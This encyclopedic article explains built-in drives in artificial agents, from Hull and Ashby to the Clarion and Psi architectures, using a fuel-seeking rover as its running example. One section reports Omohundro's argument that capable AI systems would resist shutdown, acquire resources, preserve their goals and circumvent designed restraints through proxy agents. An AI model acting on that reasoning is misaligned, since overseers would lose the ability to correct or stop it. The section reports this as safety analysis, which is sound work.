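# Built-in drives and value systems in artificial agents

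## What is a built-in drive?

A built-in drive is a standing motive that comes from an artificial agent's design rather than from any one task. An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a simulated creature or a program that operates other software. Designers have given agents drives to maintain their energy, stay near people and learn. Roboticists borrowed the idea from the psychology of animal behaviour because task instructions leave a gap, which Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007) describe in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* as the question of what motivates cognition at all. Something has to steer what a system attends to, which action it selects and how it develops, including in circumstances its designers never planned for.

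A rover on a distant planet, for example, burns fuel to move and uses water to cool its engine. Its designers also built it to explore, so when nothing more urgent comes up, it drives into terrain it cannot yet predict. Operators on Earth send it tasks, such as mapping a crater one month and collecting rock samples the next.

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a similar machine in 1961. In Pfeifer and Scheier's retelling (*Embodied Cognitive Science*, 1999), Toda's "Fungus Eater" collects uranium ore on a distant planet and gets more reward for bringing in more ore. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Every activity uses energy, including thinking, and the machine dies when its store of fungus runs out. Toda wanted psychologists to study whole creatures of this kind, however simple, instead of isolated faculties such as memory or perception.

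### The parts of the rover's motivation

A *need* is a variable that the agent is designed to keep within a desired range. The rover has three needs: fuel, water and certainty (how well it can predict the terrain around it). The desired value of a need is its *set-point*, and the distance from the set-point is the *deficit*. If the set-point for fuel is 80 litres and the tank holds 50, the deficit is 30. A *drive* is an internal signal that grows with the deficit and pushes the agent to act on it, whatever its current task. In a simple design, the drive equals the deficit multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 2 for water and 1 for fuel, a 20-litre water shortage produces a stronger drive than a 30-litre fuel shortage.

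Drives produce *motives*. A motive is anything in the agent that specifies something to do or achieve. "Refuel" is a motive, and so is the operators' order to map the crater. A motive becomes a *goal* when the rover selects it to act on. A goal is a specific state the rover is trying to reach now, such as being at the northern depot.

Needs can also change how the rover works without changing its goals. When both tanks are low, the rover might be designed to raise its arousal, so that it reacts faster and plans in less detail. Arousal and level of detail are *modulators*. *Affect* refers to emotion-like internal states that alter perception, thinking and action in this way, but the term does not imply conscious feeling.

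The rover's *value system* steers its learning by marking events as good or bad for it. When a refill ends a shortage, the value system marks the event as good, and the rover becomes more likely to take the same route next time. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, uses the term more broadly and discusses motivations themselves as artificial value systems. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates what makes the rover act now from what it learns for later.

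Changing the rover's task leaves most of this machinery alone.

| Part | Mapping the crater | Collecting rock samples |
|---|---|---|
| Needs and set-points | Fuel, water, certainty | The same |
| Drives | Grow with each deficit | The same |
| Modulators | Arousal, level of detail | The same |
| Value system | Marks a refill after a shortage as good | The same |
| Motive from the operators | Map the northern rim | Bring back ten samples |
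| Typical goal | Reach the next unmapped ridge | Reach the next outcrop |

The deficits also carry over between tasks, so a rover that finishes its map with a nearly empty tank starts the next task with a strong fuel drive.

Many of the systems that contain such parts are *cognitive architectures*, fixed designs for a whole mind that researchers can use to model many tasks. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) cautions that an architecture is not the same as the agents people build in it. Some agents use only a few of the architecture's mechanisms, and others add their own. A drive observed in one agent may therefore have been added to that agent rather than being part of the architecture.

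### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most work on learning agents gives them direction by another route, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in a *state* s (for the rover, its position, its tank levels and the map so far). It takes an *action* a, receives a number r, the *reward*, and arrives in a new state s′. Its *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total future reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

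r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. A common way to learn V is to compute the prediction error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) after each step, where r is the reward and s′ is the next state, and add a small fraction of δ to V(s). States that lead to reward gain value first, followed by the states that lead to them.

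Designers usually write a *task reward*, which is a reward for one task, such as one point for every square metre a rover maps. The reward doesn't have to include fuel. Training can still teach the rover to refuel, since it can't map without fuel, but only as a means to mapping. Other designs compute the reward from the agent's own needs.

### Where the idea came from

The American psychologist Clark Hull made drive a term in an equation. In Hull's account, as Dewey (2007) summarises it, a biological need such as hunger produces an uncomfortable state of arousal, the drive, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the behaviour that came before it. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a list of principles dated 1949, set the strength of a learned response equal to a product:

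E = D × V × K × J × H

D is the drive, V the intensity of the stimulus, K the size of the incentive, J a factor that shrinks as the delay before the reward grows, and H the strength of the habit. Because the terms are multiplied, even a strong habit produces no response when the drive is zero. Hull also held that animals are born with responses to each need that are more likely than random behaviour to end it. In a robot, a tendency like this, present before learning, is called a *predisposition*.

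A drive signal that simply grows with the deficit, like the rover's, is an engineering simplification. In Hull's figures for hunger, drive rises for about the first three hours without food, levels off, rises again to a peak at around 59 hours, and then falls because starvation weakens the animal.

Hull wrote of needs that an animal has to end, whereas the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote of variables that have to stay between two limits. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an organism's "essential variables" within physiological limits. He modelled this on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the body releases adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The fall also stimulates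 appetite, so the same variable controls both a gland and a search for food. Ashby saw no break between internal regulation and behaviour. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to travel to the river, but both are regulating water. He applied the same idea to learning. A kitten may walk into a fire, but an experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin neither too hot nor too cold.

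Ashby's account fits the rover's need for fuel and water better than its exploring. Di Paolo (2006) describes essential variables as those strongly linked to survival, and a rover with no drive to explore new terrain would still survive. Treating certainty as a need extends the account from variables that keep an agent running to any variable its designers choose to regulate.

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built the idea into hardware in Bristol in the late 1940s. His robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, each had two receptors, two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes) and two motors. Walter (1953) explains in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* that, in the dark, the steering turned continuously and the photo-cell scanned the room. Moderate light stopped the scan and sent the machine forward at full speed, and strong light made it swerve away. The threshold shifted with the battery's charge, so a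 tortoise avoided its brightly lit hutch when charged but approached it when running down, and could recharge there.

This may not have worked well. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland examined a BBC newsreel in which Elsie heads straight for the hutch and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight path. Walter published better evidence, a long-exposure photograph in which a candle on Elsie's back traces a route into the hutch. According to *M. speculatrix*, a page on the history site Cyberneticzoo, automatic recharging appeared only for a brief period, with Elsie.

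A machine with two vacuum tubes does little thinking that a need might interrupt. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered the harder case of a system that reasons. Critics had objected that problem-solving programs pursued a single goal while people serve many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) replied that a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time, can serve many needs by queuing them, so that hunger, for example, waits until the current job ends. Queuing works if meeting all the needs takes only a small part of the available time and each need triggers its goal early enough to be met in time. If the rover burns 4 litres of fuel a day and may need five days to find a depot, it must start searching with at least 20 litres in the tank.

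An agent making a map may have to stop before it finishes to deal with a rockslide or a cooling system about to run dry. Simon therefore argued that a processor that handles one goal at a time needs an interrupt mechanism, which must watch for urgent conditions more or less continuously and be able to set aside the running program. For bodily needs, he proposed that each drive rises with the hours of deprivation, faster when the body stores less of what it needs, and interrupts when it crosses a threshold. He identified this mechanism with much of what people call emotion, though he doubted that it covered cases such as intense aesthetic feeling.

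Interruption can cause problems of its own. Simon noted that stimuli that keep interrupting can prevent any organised response. Pfeifer and Scheier describe a can-collecting robot that stays at its charger so long that more cans pile up than it can ever clear.

### Three tests

A great many mechanisms steer behaviour, and the word "drive" is useful only if it excludes some of them. A built-in drive should meet three tests:

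- It persists when the agent's task changes.
- It has a state of its own, which varies with the agent's condition and history and not just with progress on the task.
- It affects behaviour before any task training.

A thermostat has a set-point, detects a deviation and acts to reduce it. It does this as soon as it is installed, so it meets the test about training. It fails the test about persistence because holding the room at 20 degrees is its entire task, and turning the dial changes the task and the set-point together. It also regulates the room's temperature rather than a condition of its own. Feedback around a set-point is therefore not enough to make a drive.

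A chess program that learns from a reward of one point per win fails all three criteria. When it is given another game, a new reward replaces the old one. No number of wins satiates it, and before training its moves are close to random. Older, hand-written chess programs are a less obvious case. Simon pointed out that they weighed several aims at once, such as protecting pieces and controlling the centre, and they did so without training. But those aims are specific to chess and don't carry over to other tasks.

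The rover's fuel drive counts as a built-in drive because it operates during mapping, sampling and idle time, follows the level in the tank, and turns a new rover with a low tank towards a depot's radio beacon before the rover has learned anything about craters. Exploring is also a drive if uncertainty about the terrain builds up as a deficit and sends the rover out during every task, but if the engineers only added a bonus for new places to the mapping reward, exploring is part of the mapping task. Elsie's roaming fits neither case. It was the machine's default movement when its photo-cell had not locked onto a light, and no internal variable grew while the machine stood still.

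### Omohundro's "basic AI drives"

In writing on AI safety, "drive" often means a tendency that no designer put there. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would come to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and preserve its goals. He assumed a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Such a system would seek space, time, energy and matter because they help with nearly all goals, and it would avoid shutdown because shutdown defeats nearly all of them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarised the case for self-protection as "being turned off means that you play no chess".

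These tendencies are instrumental, meaning that the agent adopts them as subgoals to serve its other goals. They resemble built-in drives in that they would persist through almost any change of final goal. However, they have no state of their own, and they depend on the agent being able to foresee the consequences of its actions. They are also conditional. Omohundro argued, for example, that an agent would normally protect its goals from change but might deliberately add a taste for retaliation if showing this to a rival would deter an attack.

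Two rovers can therefore behave alike for different reasons. One drives to the depot because its tank is below the set-point, the other because it has worked out that it can't finish the map with an empty tank. The operators could tell them apart by announcing that the mission ends tonight and leaving each rover enough fuel for the remaining work. The rover with the fuel drive will still go to the depot once its tank falls below the set-point, while the rover that reasons only from its task will stay at the crater because it doesn't need more fuel to finish the map.

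The two kinds of drive also call for different remedies. An engineer can lower the rover's set-point or delete its fuel drive, but the chess robot has no separate self-protection component to remove. Designers could instead try adding an opposing drive. Omohundro considered giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code, to keep it from improving itself. He expected a capable system to treat the revulsion as an obstacle and get around it, for instance by building proxy agents to do the forbidden computation. He based this prediction on general reasoning about goal-directed systems, not on an experiment, and it assumes that the revulsion would remain a constraint on the system's goals rather than become one of those goals.

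## How does an unmet need become a choice of action?

Simon's queue and interrupt explain when a need takes over from a running program, but not how strong each need should be at a given moment or which goal it should lead to. Many agent designs do not specify these either. In the belief-desire-intention model, a standard way of describing agents, the designer supplies the desires. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) objects that the model does not explain where desires come from or how they change in strength, and names Clarion as a closer precursor of its own design.

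Clarion is a cognitive architecture that the cognitive scientist Ron Sun designed as a model of the human mind. It has four subsystems. The motivational subsystem contains the drives and goals, and the metacognitive subsystem regulates the others, partly by selecting the goal. The action-centred subsystem chooses actions, and the non-action-centred subsystem stores facts and reasons with them. Each subsystem has two levels. The bottom level uses neural networks for fast processes that people can't easily describe, and the top level uses symbols and rules for deliberate ones. Drives belong to the bottom level and goals to the top.

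Sun summarises the sequence from drive to action in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024). The situation and the agent's own propensities activate drives. The metacognitive subsystem then selects a goal that would satisfy the active drives, and the action-centred subsystem picks an action that suits both the goal and the situation. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time.

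### Clarion's drives

Clarion's *primary drives* are built in. The tutorial *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012) divides them into two groups. The low-level drives mostly concern bodily needs, such as food, water, sleep, reproduction and avoiding physical danger. The high-level drives are mostly social: affiliation and belongingness, dominance and power, recognition and achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (being like others), fairness, honour, nurturance, conservation and curiosity. The list draws on inventories of human motives by psychologists such as Henry Murray and Steven Reiss. Designers can weight each drive differently from agent to agent, which is how Clarion represents differences in personality.

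*Derived drives* are easier to change. An agent acquires some of them through conditioning while it satisfies its primary drives. For example, a rover that keeps finding fuel near radio masts might develop a drive to approach masts. Others come from instructions. If a new instruction replaces such a drive, the drive does not meet the requirement of persisting across tasks and is closer to an ordinary assignment.

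Clarion's "deficit" is also broader than the distance from a set-point. Wilson and colleagues, unlike Hull, include all internally felt needs, whether or not behaviour reduces them. A deficit can be a shortage, such as a lack of fuel, which refuelling removes. It can also be a lasting sensitivity, such as a tendency to become anxious in company, which may stay the same whatever the agent does.

### From deficit to drive strength

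The basic formula for the strength of a drive d is:

strength(d) = gain(d) × stimulus(d) × deficit(d) + baseline(d)

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, so a depot in view gives the fuel drive a high stimulus. The gain is the drive's weight in this agent. The baseline is the strength when the product is zero.

As in Hull's equation, the factors are multiplied, so the product is zero if any factor is zero. A rover with a full tank sensibly ignores depots. But with a baseline of zero, a rover with an empty tank and no depot in view would also have no fuel drive, so it would not start searching. *Intermediate MS & MCS Setup* (Wilson, 2012), a guide to the Clarion software, includes sample output showing this effect. An affiliation drive with a deficit of 0.50 and a stimulus of 0 has a strength of 0, while an autonomy drive with almost the same deficit and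 a stimulus of 1 has a strength of 0.50.

Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, give a variant that avoids the problem:

strength(d) = gain(d) × max(k × deficit(d), stimulus(d) × deficit(d))

The constant k guarantees a minimum response to the deficit even when the stimulus is zero. Food needs this minimum because the agent has to look for food it can't see. Its gain is 0.95 and its k is 0.30. Avoiding danger has a gain of 0.98 and no minimum, since the agent doesn't need to flee when there is no danger. The danger formula replaces the deficit with certainty, meaning how sure the agent is of the danger, which the 2012 tutorial calls sensitivity.

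Suppose the rover uses the food numbers for fuel, with a deficit of 0 for a full tank and 1 for an empty one. Its tank is low, and it is near a slope that might collapse.

| Drive and situation | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel: deficit 0.8, no depot in view | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Fuel: deficit 0.8, depot in view (stimulus 0.9) | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Danger: stimulus 0.5, certainty 0.9 | 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.44 |

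With no depot in view, danger is the stronger drive and the rover backs away from the slope. When a depot comes into view, the fuel drive triples and the choice reverses, although the tank is no emptier than before.

The formula meets two criteria for a good method of choosing actions. Clarion's designers credit both to Tyrrell, who built a simulated world in 1993 for comparing such methods. The first is *proportionality*, which means that a drive should grow in proportion to the deficit. Halving the rover's fuel deficit halves its fuel drive. The second is *opportunism*, which means taking account of what the situation offers.

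The published numbers are examples rather than measurements, with some odd consequences. Without a depot in view, even an empty tank produces a drive strength of only 0.29, so the rover would never put searching for fuel ahead of avoiding this moderate hazard. Because affiliation has a baseline of 0.20, an agent with no food in sight would have a stronger drive for company than for food until its food deficit reached about 0.70. A designer who wants hunger to override everything else near starvation needs a larger k or a curve that steepens as the deficit grows.

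### From drives to a goal

The metacognitive subsystem converts drive strengths into goal strengths. For each goal g, it adds up the support from all the drives:

strength(g) = Σ relevance(d, g) × strength(d)

The sum runs over the drives, and relevance(d, g) measures how well goal g would address drive d in the current situation. Suppose the depot is in view but the direct route to it passes under the unstable slope. The relevance values below are made up for illustration.

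| Goal | Relevance to fuel | Relevance to danger | Goal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the depot | 1.0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Back away from the slope | 0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Take a longer, safer route to the depot | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

Under a *winner-take-all* rule, only the strongest drive counts. Here that is fuel, so the rover drives straight under the slope, which is the best option for fuel. If every drive contributes to the sum, the rover takes the longer route. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a vote, call it "balance of interests", and prefer it to winner-take-all. It meets another of Tyrrell's criteria, the *combination of preferences*, because it can find a compromise that is not the best option for any single drive.

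An agent can handle many conflicting needs well without weighing them all in parallel, as a vote does. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson ran experiments in Tyrrell's simulated world, which changes quickly and presents many conflicting goals. A system that organised its reactions in a hierarchy outperformed fully parallel ones. The result doesn't count directly against Clarion, which weighs its drives together but then commits to one goal.

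Clarion usually adds some randomness to the choice. It selects each goal with a probability proportional to e^(strength/τ), where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. With τ at 0.1, the rover takes the longer route about 80 per cent of the time, drives straight to the depot 18 per cent of the time and backs away 2 per cent of the time. At a lower temperature, Clarion almost always selects the strongest goal.

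How sensibly the agent chooses depends largely on the relevance values, which the programmer enters by hand in Wilson's guide. The earlier slides suggest calculating them from how well each goal has served each drive in the past, which would let an agent correct a bad value. The software also adds a second sum, over inputs other than drives, to the strength of each goal. An order from the rover's operators could be one of these inputs and compete with the rover's needs without being tied to any drive.

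### Holding on to a goal and letting it go

A rover that recalculated its goal at every step could waste fuel changing direction. Suppose it has only two goals, reaching the depot and backing away from the slope, each relevant to one drive, and always pursues the stronger one. Each time a ridge hides the depot, the strength of the depot goal drops from 0.68 to 0.23, below the slope goal's 0.44, and the rover turns back. When the depot reappears, it turns round again. To prevent this, Wilson and colleagues add a bonus to the current goal. With a bonus of 0.25, the depot goal is at 0.48 when the depot is hidden, so the rover keeps heading there. Tyrrell's criteria include this tendency to continue a sequence of actions.

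Another criterion, *persistence*, is that an agent should go on satisfying a need beyond the bare minimum. As the rover refuels, its deficit falls and its fuel drive weakens. Without the bonus, the danger drive overtakes the fuel drive when the deficit falls to 0.52, so the rover leaves with its tank about half full. With the bonus, it stays until the deficit is 0.22 and leaves with the tank nearly four-fifths full.

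The bonus must be small enough to allow *interruption*, the criterion that a much more urgent drive should be able to displace the current goal. If the slope starts to collapse, the danger stimulus and certainty both rise to 1, and the danger drive reaches 0.98, which exceeds the depot goal's strength of 0.93 including the bonus. With a bonus of 0.30, the depot goal would have a strength of 0.984, and the rover would continue towards the depot under falling rock. The formula doesn't guarantee interruption, so a designer has to test the bonus against the worst emergencies the agent may face.

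An interrupted goal also has to be stored somewhere. Clarion offers two methods. In a *goal stack*, a new goal covers the old one, which becomes active again only when the agent removes everything above it. In a *goal list*, all the goals stay available and compete. Each goal on the list has an activation that rises when the agent sets the goal and decays with time:

activation = initial value + c × Σ t^(−d)

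Here t is the time since each occasion when the agent set the goal, and c and d are constants (d is a decay rate, not a drive). With c at 1 and d at 0.5, a goal set four minutes ago gains 0.5 and a goal set 100 minutes ago gains 0.1. Wilson and colleagues consider the list more realistic because it makes switching between goals easier. With a list, a rover can map a ridge on its way to the refuelling depot, instead of having to finish or abandon refuelling first, as it would with a stack.

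### From a goal to an action

The goal and the current state go to both levels of the action-centred subsystem. At the bottom level, a neural network estimates a value Q for each possible action, and actions with higher values are more likely to be chosen. At the top level, rules specify an action for a given state and goal. A rover heading for the depot might have a trained network that steers it round boulders and a rule that stops it at the edge of a cliff. When the two levels select different actions, the metacognitive subsystem chooses between them at random, with a probability it can adjust.

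Drives can change this probability as well as the goal, much as needs in the Psi architecture alter how an agent thinks. In Clarion, strong avoidance drives correspond to anxiety. A little anxiety maintains or increases explicit control, but a lot reduces it, so the agent falls back on its trained responses.

### Tests against human data

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun describes Clarion as well validated against psychological data. Three papers that simulate human motivation test how drives affect explicit control much more than how they affect the choice of a goal. None of the three simulates competition between two drives, so the vote, the bonus and the food and danger formulas do not affect the results.

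#### Stereotyping under social pressure

*A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) models an experiment that Lambert and colleagues published in 2003. The 127 participants had to identify objects as tools or guns. In each trial they saw a black or a white face for 200 milliseconds and then the object for 100 milliseconds, and they had 550 milliseconds in total to respond. One group believed their answers would stay private, while the other expected to discuss them with other participants. People mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a black face, and this bias was stronger in the group that expected to discuss its answers.

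Lambert and colleagues separated two possible causes of these errors. *Control* is the estimated probability that a person responds to the object itself. It equals the rate of correct answers when the face and object match the stereotype minus the rate of stereotyped errors when they don't. *Bias* is the probability of answering "gun" when control fails. Control was about .60 in private and .53 in public, while bias after a black face was .56 in both groups.

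The simulation used a single drive, honour, meaning adherence to social norms. Its strength s depended on an agent's predisposition to anxiety x, on a scale from 0 to 5:

- private group: s = tanh(0.12x)
- public group: s = tanh(0.36x)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the same predisposition produces a stronger drive in public. The metacognitive subsystem then set the level of control:

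control = −0.38s² + 0.2s + 0.58

For an agent in the middle of the anxiety scale (x = 2.5), the drive rises from 0.29 in private to 0.72 in public, which lowers control from 0.61 to 0.53. The agent applies its rules for telling tools from guns when control succeeds, and a neural network produces the answer when it fails. Wilson and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 examples, in which a black face appeared with a gun about 56 per cent of the time and a white face about half the time.

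| Measure | People | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control in private (black / white face) | .61 / .60 | .60 / .60 |
| Control in public (black / white face) | .53 / .53 | .52 / .52 |
| Bias in private (black / white face) | .56 / .53 | .57 / .50 |
| Bias in public (black / white face) | .56 / .49 | .56 / .51 |

The model matches the human data closely, but some of its settings came from those data. Wilson and colleagues took the 56 per cent pairing rate from the human bias estimate, and they used two tanh slopes because anxious people had shown less control in public. They cite earlier research for the inverted-U shape but not for the three numbers in the control equation. With two slopes, three coefficients, two pairing rates and a temperature, the model has at least eight hand-set numbers that help determine its levels of control and bias. The error rates are not independent evidence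 either, since the rate of stereotyped errors is (1 − control) × bias. In private, this formula gives .23 for tools after a black face, and the simulated agents' rate was .22.

The simulation shows that a loss of control is enough to produce this pattern of errors. Its designers also take it as support for the view that social anxiety weakens control rather than strengthening the stereotype. But anxiety could not strengthen the stereotype in the model, because the network's training was complete before the test began. To compare the two explanations, they would have had to build a second model in which anxiety changed the bias and see which model fitted better.

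#### Air-traffic control

Ambitious targets can make beginners perform worse. In a 1989 experiment by Kanfer and Ackerman, participants landed simulated planes under time pressure. Some were told to do their best, and others to score 2,200 points, which only about one in ten were expected to reach. Among people who had practised the keystrokes but not the rules, those given the target landed fewer planes than those told to do their best, whether their ability was high or low.

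Brooks, Wilson and Sun proposed in *The Effects of Performance Motivation* that having a target raises people's anxiety and makes them rely more on explicit rules, which interferes with learning by practice. In their simulation, agents with a target had a .20 probability of using the top level on each step, compared with .05 for agents without one. The agents with a target landed fewer planes, as did people with a target. The original data were no longer available, so the comparison with people was only qualitative. People learned faster than the agents in the early trials. The agents approached human scores only after extra training between trials, in which each trial was replayed about five times on average.

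No drive was active in this simulation. Brooks and colleagues reasoned that the drives' effect would be constant for each participant, so they entered the two probabilities directly. The result therefore supports the claim that relying too much on rules can slow learning, but it would be the same if the agents had no motivational subsystem. The theory is also flexible enough to fit opposite effects of pressure. Pressure lowers explicit control in the stereotyping task and raises it in air-traffic control, and performance suffers in both. An inverted U allows both effects, so a stricter test would measure people's anxiety first and predict which side of the curve they are on.

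#### Self-control

Drive strengths do change during a task in the first of two simulations by Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*. It models a 2007 experiment by Schmeichel in which some participants had to ignore words on a video screen before taking a memory test. In Clarion, ignoring the words partly satisfies the achievement drive, so its deficit falls. The utility of explicit processing falls with it:

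utility = explicitness × (α × value − c)

The value is the sum of each drive's strength times how well the goal satisfies that drive. The constant α weights the benefit, and c is the penalty for thinking explicitly. With α at 1 and c at 0.16, explicit thinking is worthwhile only when the value exceeds 0.16. An agent whose achievement drive has weakened relies more on its trained responses and remembers less.

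| Memory test | People: ignored words / did not | Simulated: ignored words / did not |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 32.9 / 34.7 | 31.8 / 35.1 |
| Second test | 34.9 / 38.3 | 33.5 / 38.0 |

Gomez and Sun report no statistically significant differences between groups in either the human or the simulated data, so the simulation reproduces an effect that may not exist. They also built the difference into the model by setting the deficit to fall at a rate of 0.54 for agents that ignored the words and 0.36 for the others. Including these rates, the motivational and metacognitive parts of the model use nine numbers to produce four group averages, and the memory network adds more. Gomez and Sun say that the exact values don't matter, that they based their adjustments on earlier work, and that they did not attempt a quantitative fit.

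Gomez and Sun also simulated food choice. In a 2008 experiment by Friese and colleagues, 85 people memorised either one digit or eight and then picked five items from a selection of fruit and chocolate. With one digit to remember, the number of chocolates people picked correlated at .60 with their stated preferences and at .12 with an indirect measure of their automatic ones. With eight digits, the correlations were .24 and .45. The simulated values, in the same order, were .60, .11, .23 and .45. With groups of just over 40, the correlations in a repeat of the human experiment would typically differ by around 0.1, so matching them to within .01 is no better evidence than matching the general pattern. Gomez and Sun produced that pattern with a setting outside the drives, assigning explicitness levels of 0.7 to 1.0 to agents with one digit to remember and 0.4 to 0.6 to agents with eight.

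## How do drives change emotion and the way an agent thinks?

In Clarion, drives mostly determine what an agent does. They affect how it thinks mainly by shifting the balance between explicit rules and trained responses. Needs have a wider influence in Psi, a theory of human action by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose group at the University of Bamberg partly implemented it as a computer program. In Psi, needs change how fast an agent reacts, how carefully it plans and how easily it can be distracted, and Dörner regards these changes as the agent's emotions. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach later turned the theory into a cognitive architecture called MicroPsi.

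### Bodily, social and cognitive needs

A Psi agent usually controls a simulated robot with a steam engine. Its bodily needs are fuel, water and freedom from damage. *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (Elkady, 2006), a dissertation that Dörner supervised, describes three further needs that concern information. Dörner pictures each as a tank that events fill or drain.

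- *Certainty* is the ability to predict what will happen. Correct predictions fill the tank and surprises drain it. Even an unwelcome prediction counts, so a rover that expects a dead end and finds one gains certainty.
- *Competence* is the agent's estimate of its ability to cope. It rises when the agent satisfies a need and falls when a need goes unmet for a long time. Any action that has an effect also raises it a little, and Dörner gives vandalism as an example of behaviour that serves this need.
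- *Affiliation* is the need for social contact. Signs of acceptance, such as a smile, fill the tank, and signs of disapproval drain it.

The number of needs varies between versions. Dörner and Güss (2013) count five basic human needs in *PSI*. MicroPsi groups its needs as physiological, social and cognitive, and adds aesthetics and "honour", meaning conformity to internalised norms. A MicroPsi agent stays alive by maintaining its food, water and physical condition, and has no separate need for survival.

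An unmet need does not always reach the agent's decision-making. When the water in the boiler runs low, Psi first refills the boiler from a reserve tank, much as the body in Ashby's example releases stored glucose before it searches for food. The agent starts looking for water only if the reserve is too low.

In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach calls the signal of an unmet need an *urge*. The urge corresponds to a drive and equals the deficit.

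When a need changes towards its set-point, the agent receives a pleasure signal, and when it changes away, a displeasure signal. If the rover's set-point for fuel is 80 litres and its tank holds 30, adding 20 litres produces pleasure even though the tank is still 30 litres short. A rover sitting at a depot with a full tank gets no pleasure from it, because its fuel level isn't changing. These signals are Psi's value system. Pleasure teaches the agent to treat the present situation as a goal and strengthens the actions that led there, while displeasure teaches it to avoid the situation.

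Each need in MicroPsi has a weight, a gain (how much satisfaction a success brings), a loss (how much a failure costs) and a decay (how fast the need returns by itself). Bach uses these four numbers to represent personality. An agent with high loss and decay for competence and certainty reacts strongly to failure and constantly needs reassurance, which Bach equates with neuroticism. An agent whose affiliation decays quickly has to keep seeking company, as an extravert does.

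### The modulators

*Arousal*, which Dörner's group also calls activation, is a general readiness to act. It depends roughly on the sum of all the needs, so several moderate shortages can raise it as much as one severe shortage. High arousal speeds up the agent's processing and changes the other modulators.

*Resolution level* is the precision with which the agent compares what it perceives with what it remembers. At a high level, comparisons are slow but reliable. At a low level, the agent treats different things as the same and recalls fewer possible actions. It also plans without considering side effects. The importance of the current goal raises the resolution level, while urgency and the combined pressure of other needs lower it. A rover with a week's fuel left can therefore plan its route to a depot carefully, but one short of fuel and water will make only a rough plan.

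The *selection threshold* is the margin by which another motive must exceed the current one to replace it. Psi ranks its motives by the size of the deficit, the time left to deal with it and the chance of success. Clarion's bonus for the current goal has the same effect as the threshold, but its designer sets it in advance, whereas Psi's threshold rises with arousal. The higher threshold keeps the agent pursuing its current goal under pressure, but makes it slower to notice opportunities and unexpected dangers. A Psi agent could therefore raise its own threshold until it is as dangerous as an oversized bonus in Clarion.

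Some versions add a fourth modulator, the rate at which the agent checks its surroundings for changes. Low certainty normally raises this rate, but high competence reduces the need to check because the agent can cope with surprises.

### How a failed plan becomes anger

Suppose the rover is low on fuel and climbing a ramp to the depot. It has climbed this ramp many times, but today its wheels slip and it fails four times. MicroPsi measures general competence as a running average of successes and failures. If the average covers the last ten attempts, and the ten before today all succeeded, competence drops from 1.0 to 0.6. Certainty drops too, because the rover wrongly predicted each time that it would reach the top.

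The rover now has deficits in fuel, competence and certainty, so its arousal rises. Its resolution level falls, so it no longer recalls the longer route round the hill. Its selection threshold rises, so it ignores a nearby water source. It checks its surroundings less often, so it does not detect that gravel has covered the ramp. It drives at the ramp again, faster than before.

An observer would probably call this anger, although no part of the rover represents anger. Dörner and Starker describe the same sequence in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, where a sudden loss of competence leads to high arousal and rough planning, then to swift, risky action. Dörner's group considers this response useful in most situations that provoke it, because an obstacle often requires speed and persistence, but it does not help the rover much in loose gravel.

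The modulators alone do not explain which emotion an agent has. In an account of fear that Elkady quotes, a warning of danger raises arousal and the selection threshold, lowers the resolution level and at first reduces checking, which are the same settings as for anger. Dörner's rules for competence don't fully separate fear from anger either. Low competence makes an agent prefer flight to aggression when it can flee, but it also makes aggression more attractive, since attacking something is an easy way to have a strong effect.

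Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, deals with this by adding the event or object that the emotion is about.

| Emotion | Situation | Arousal | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | An obstacle, usually another agent, has blocked an important goal | High | Low resolution, high selection threshold, tendency to punish the obstacle |
| Fear | The agent expects something harmful | High | Displeasure |
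| Anxiety | The agent is uncertain and its competence is low | High | Frequent checks of the surroundings |
| Sadness | Every known way to an important goal is blocked, with no obstacle to act against | Low | Greater need for affiliation, less readiness to act |
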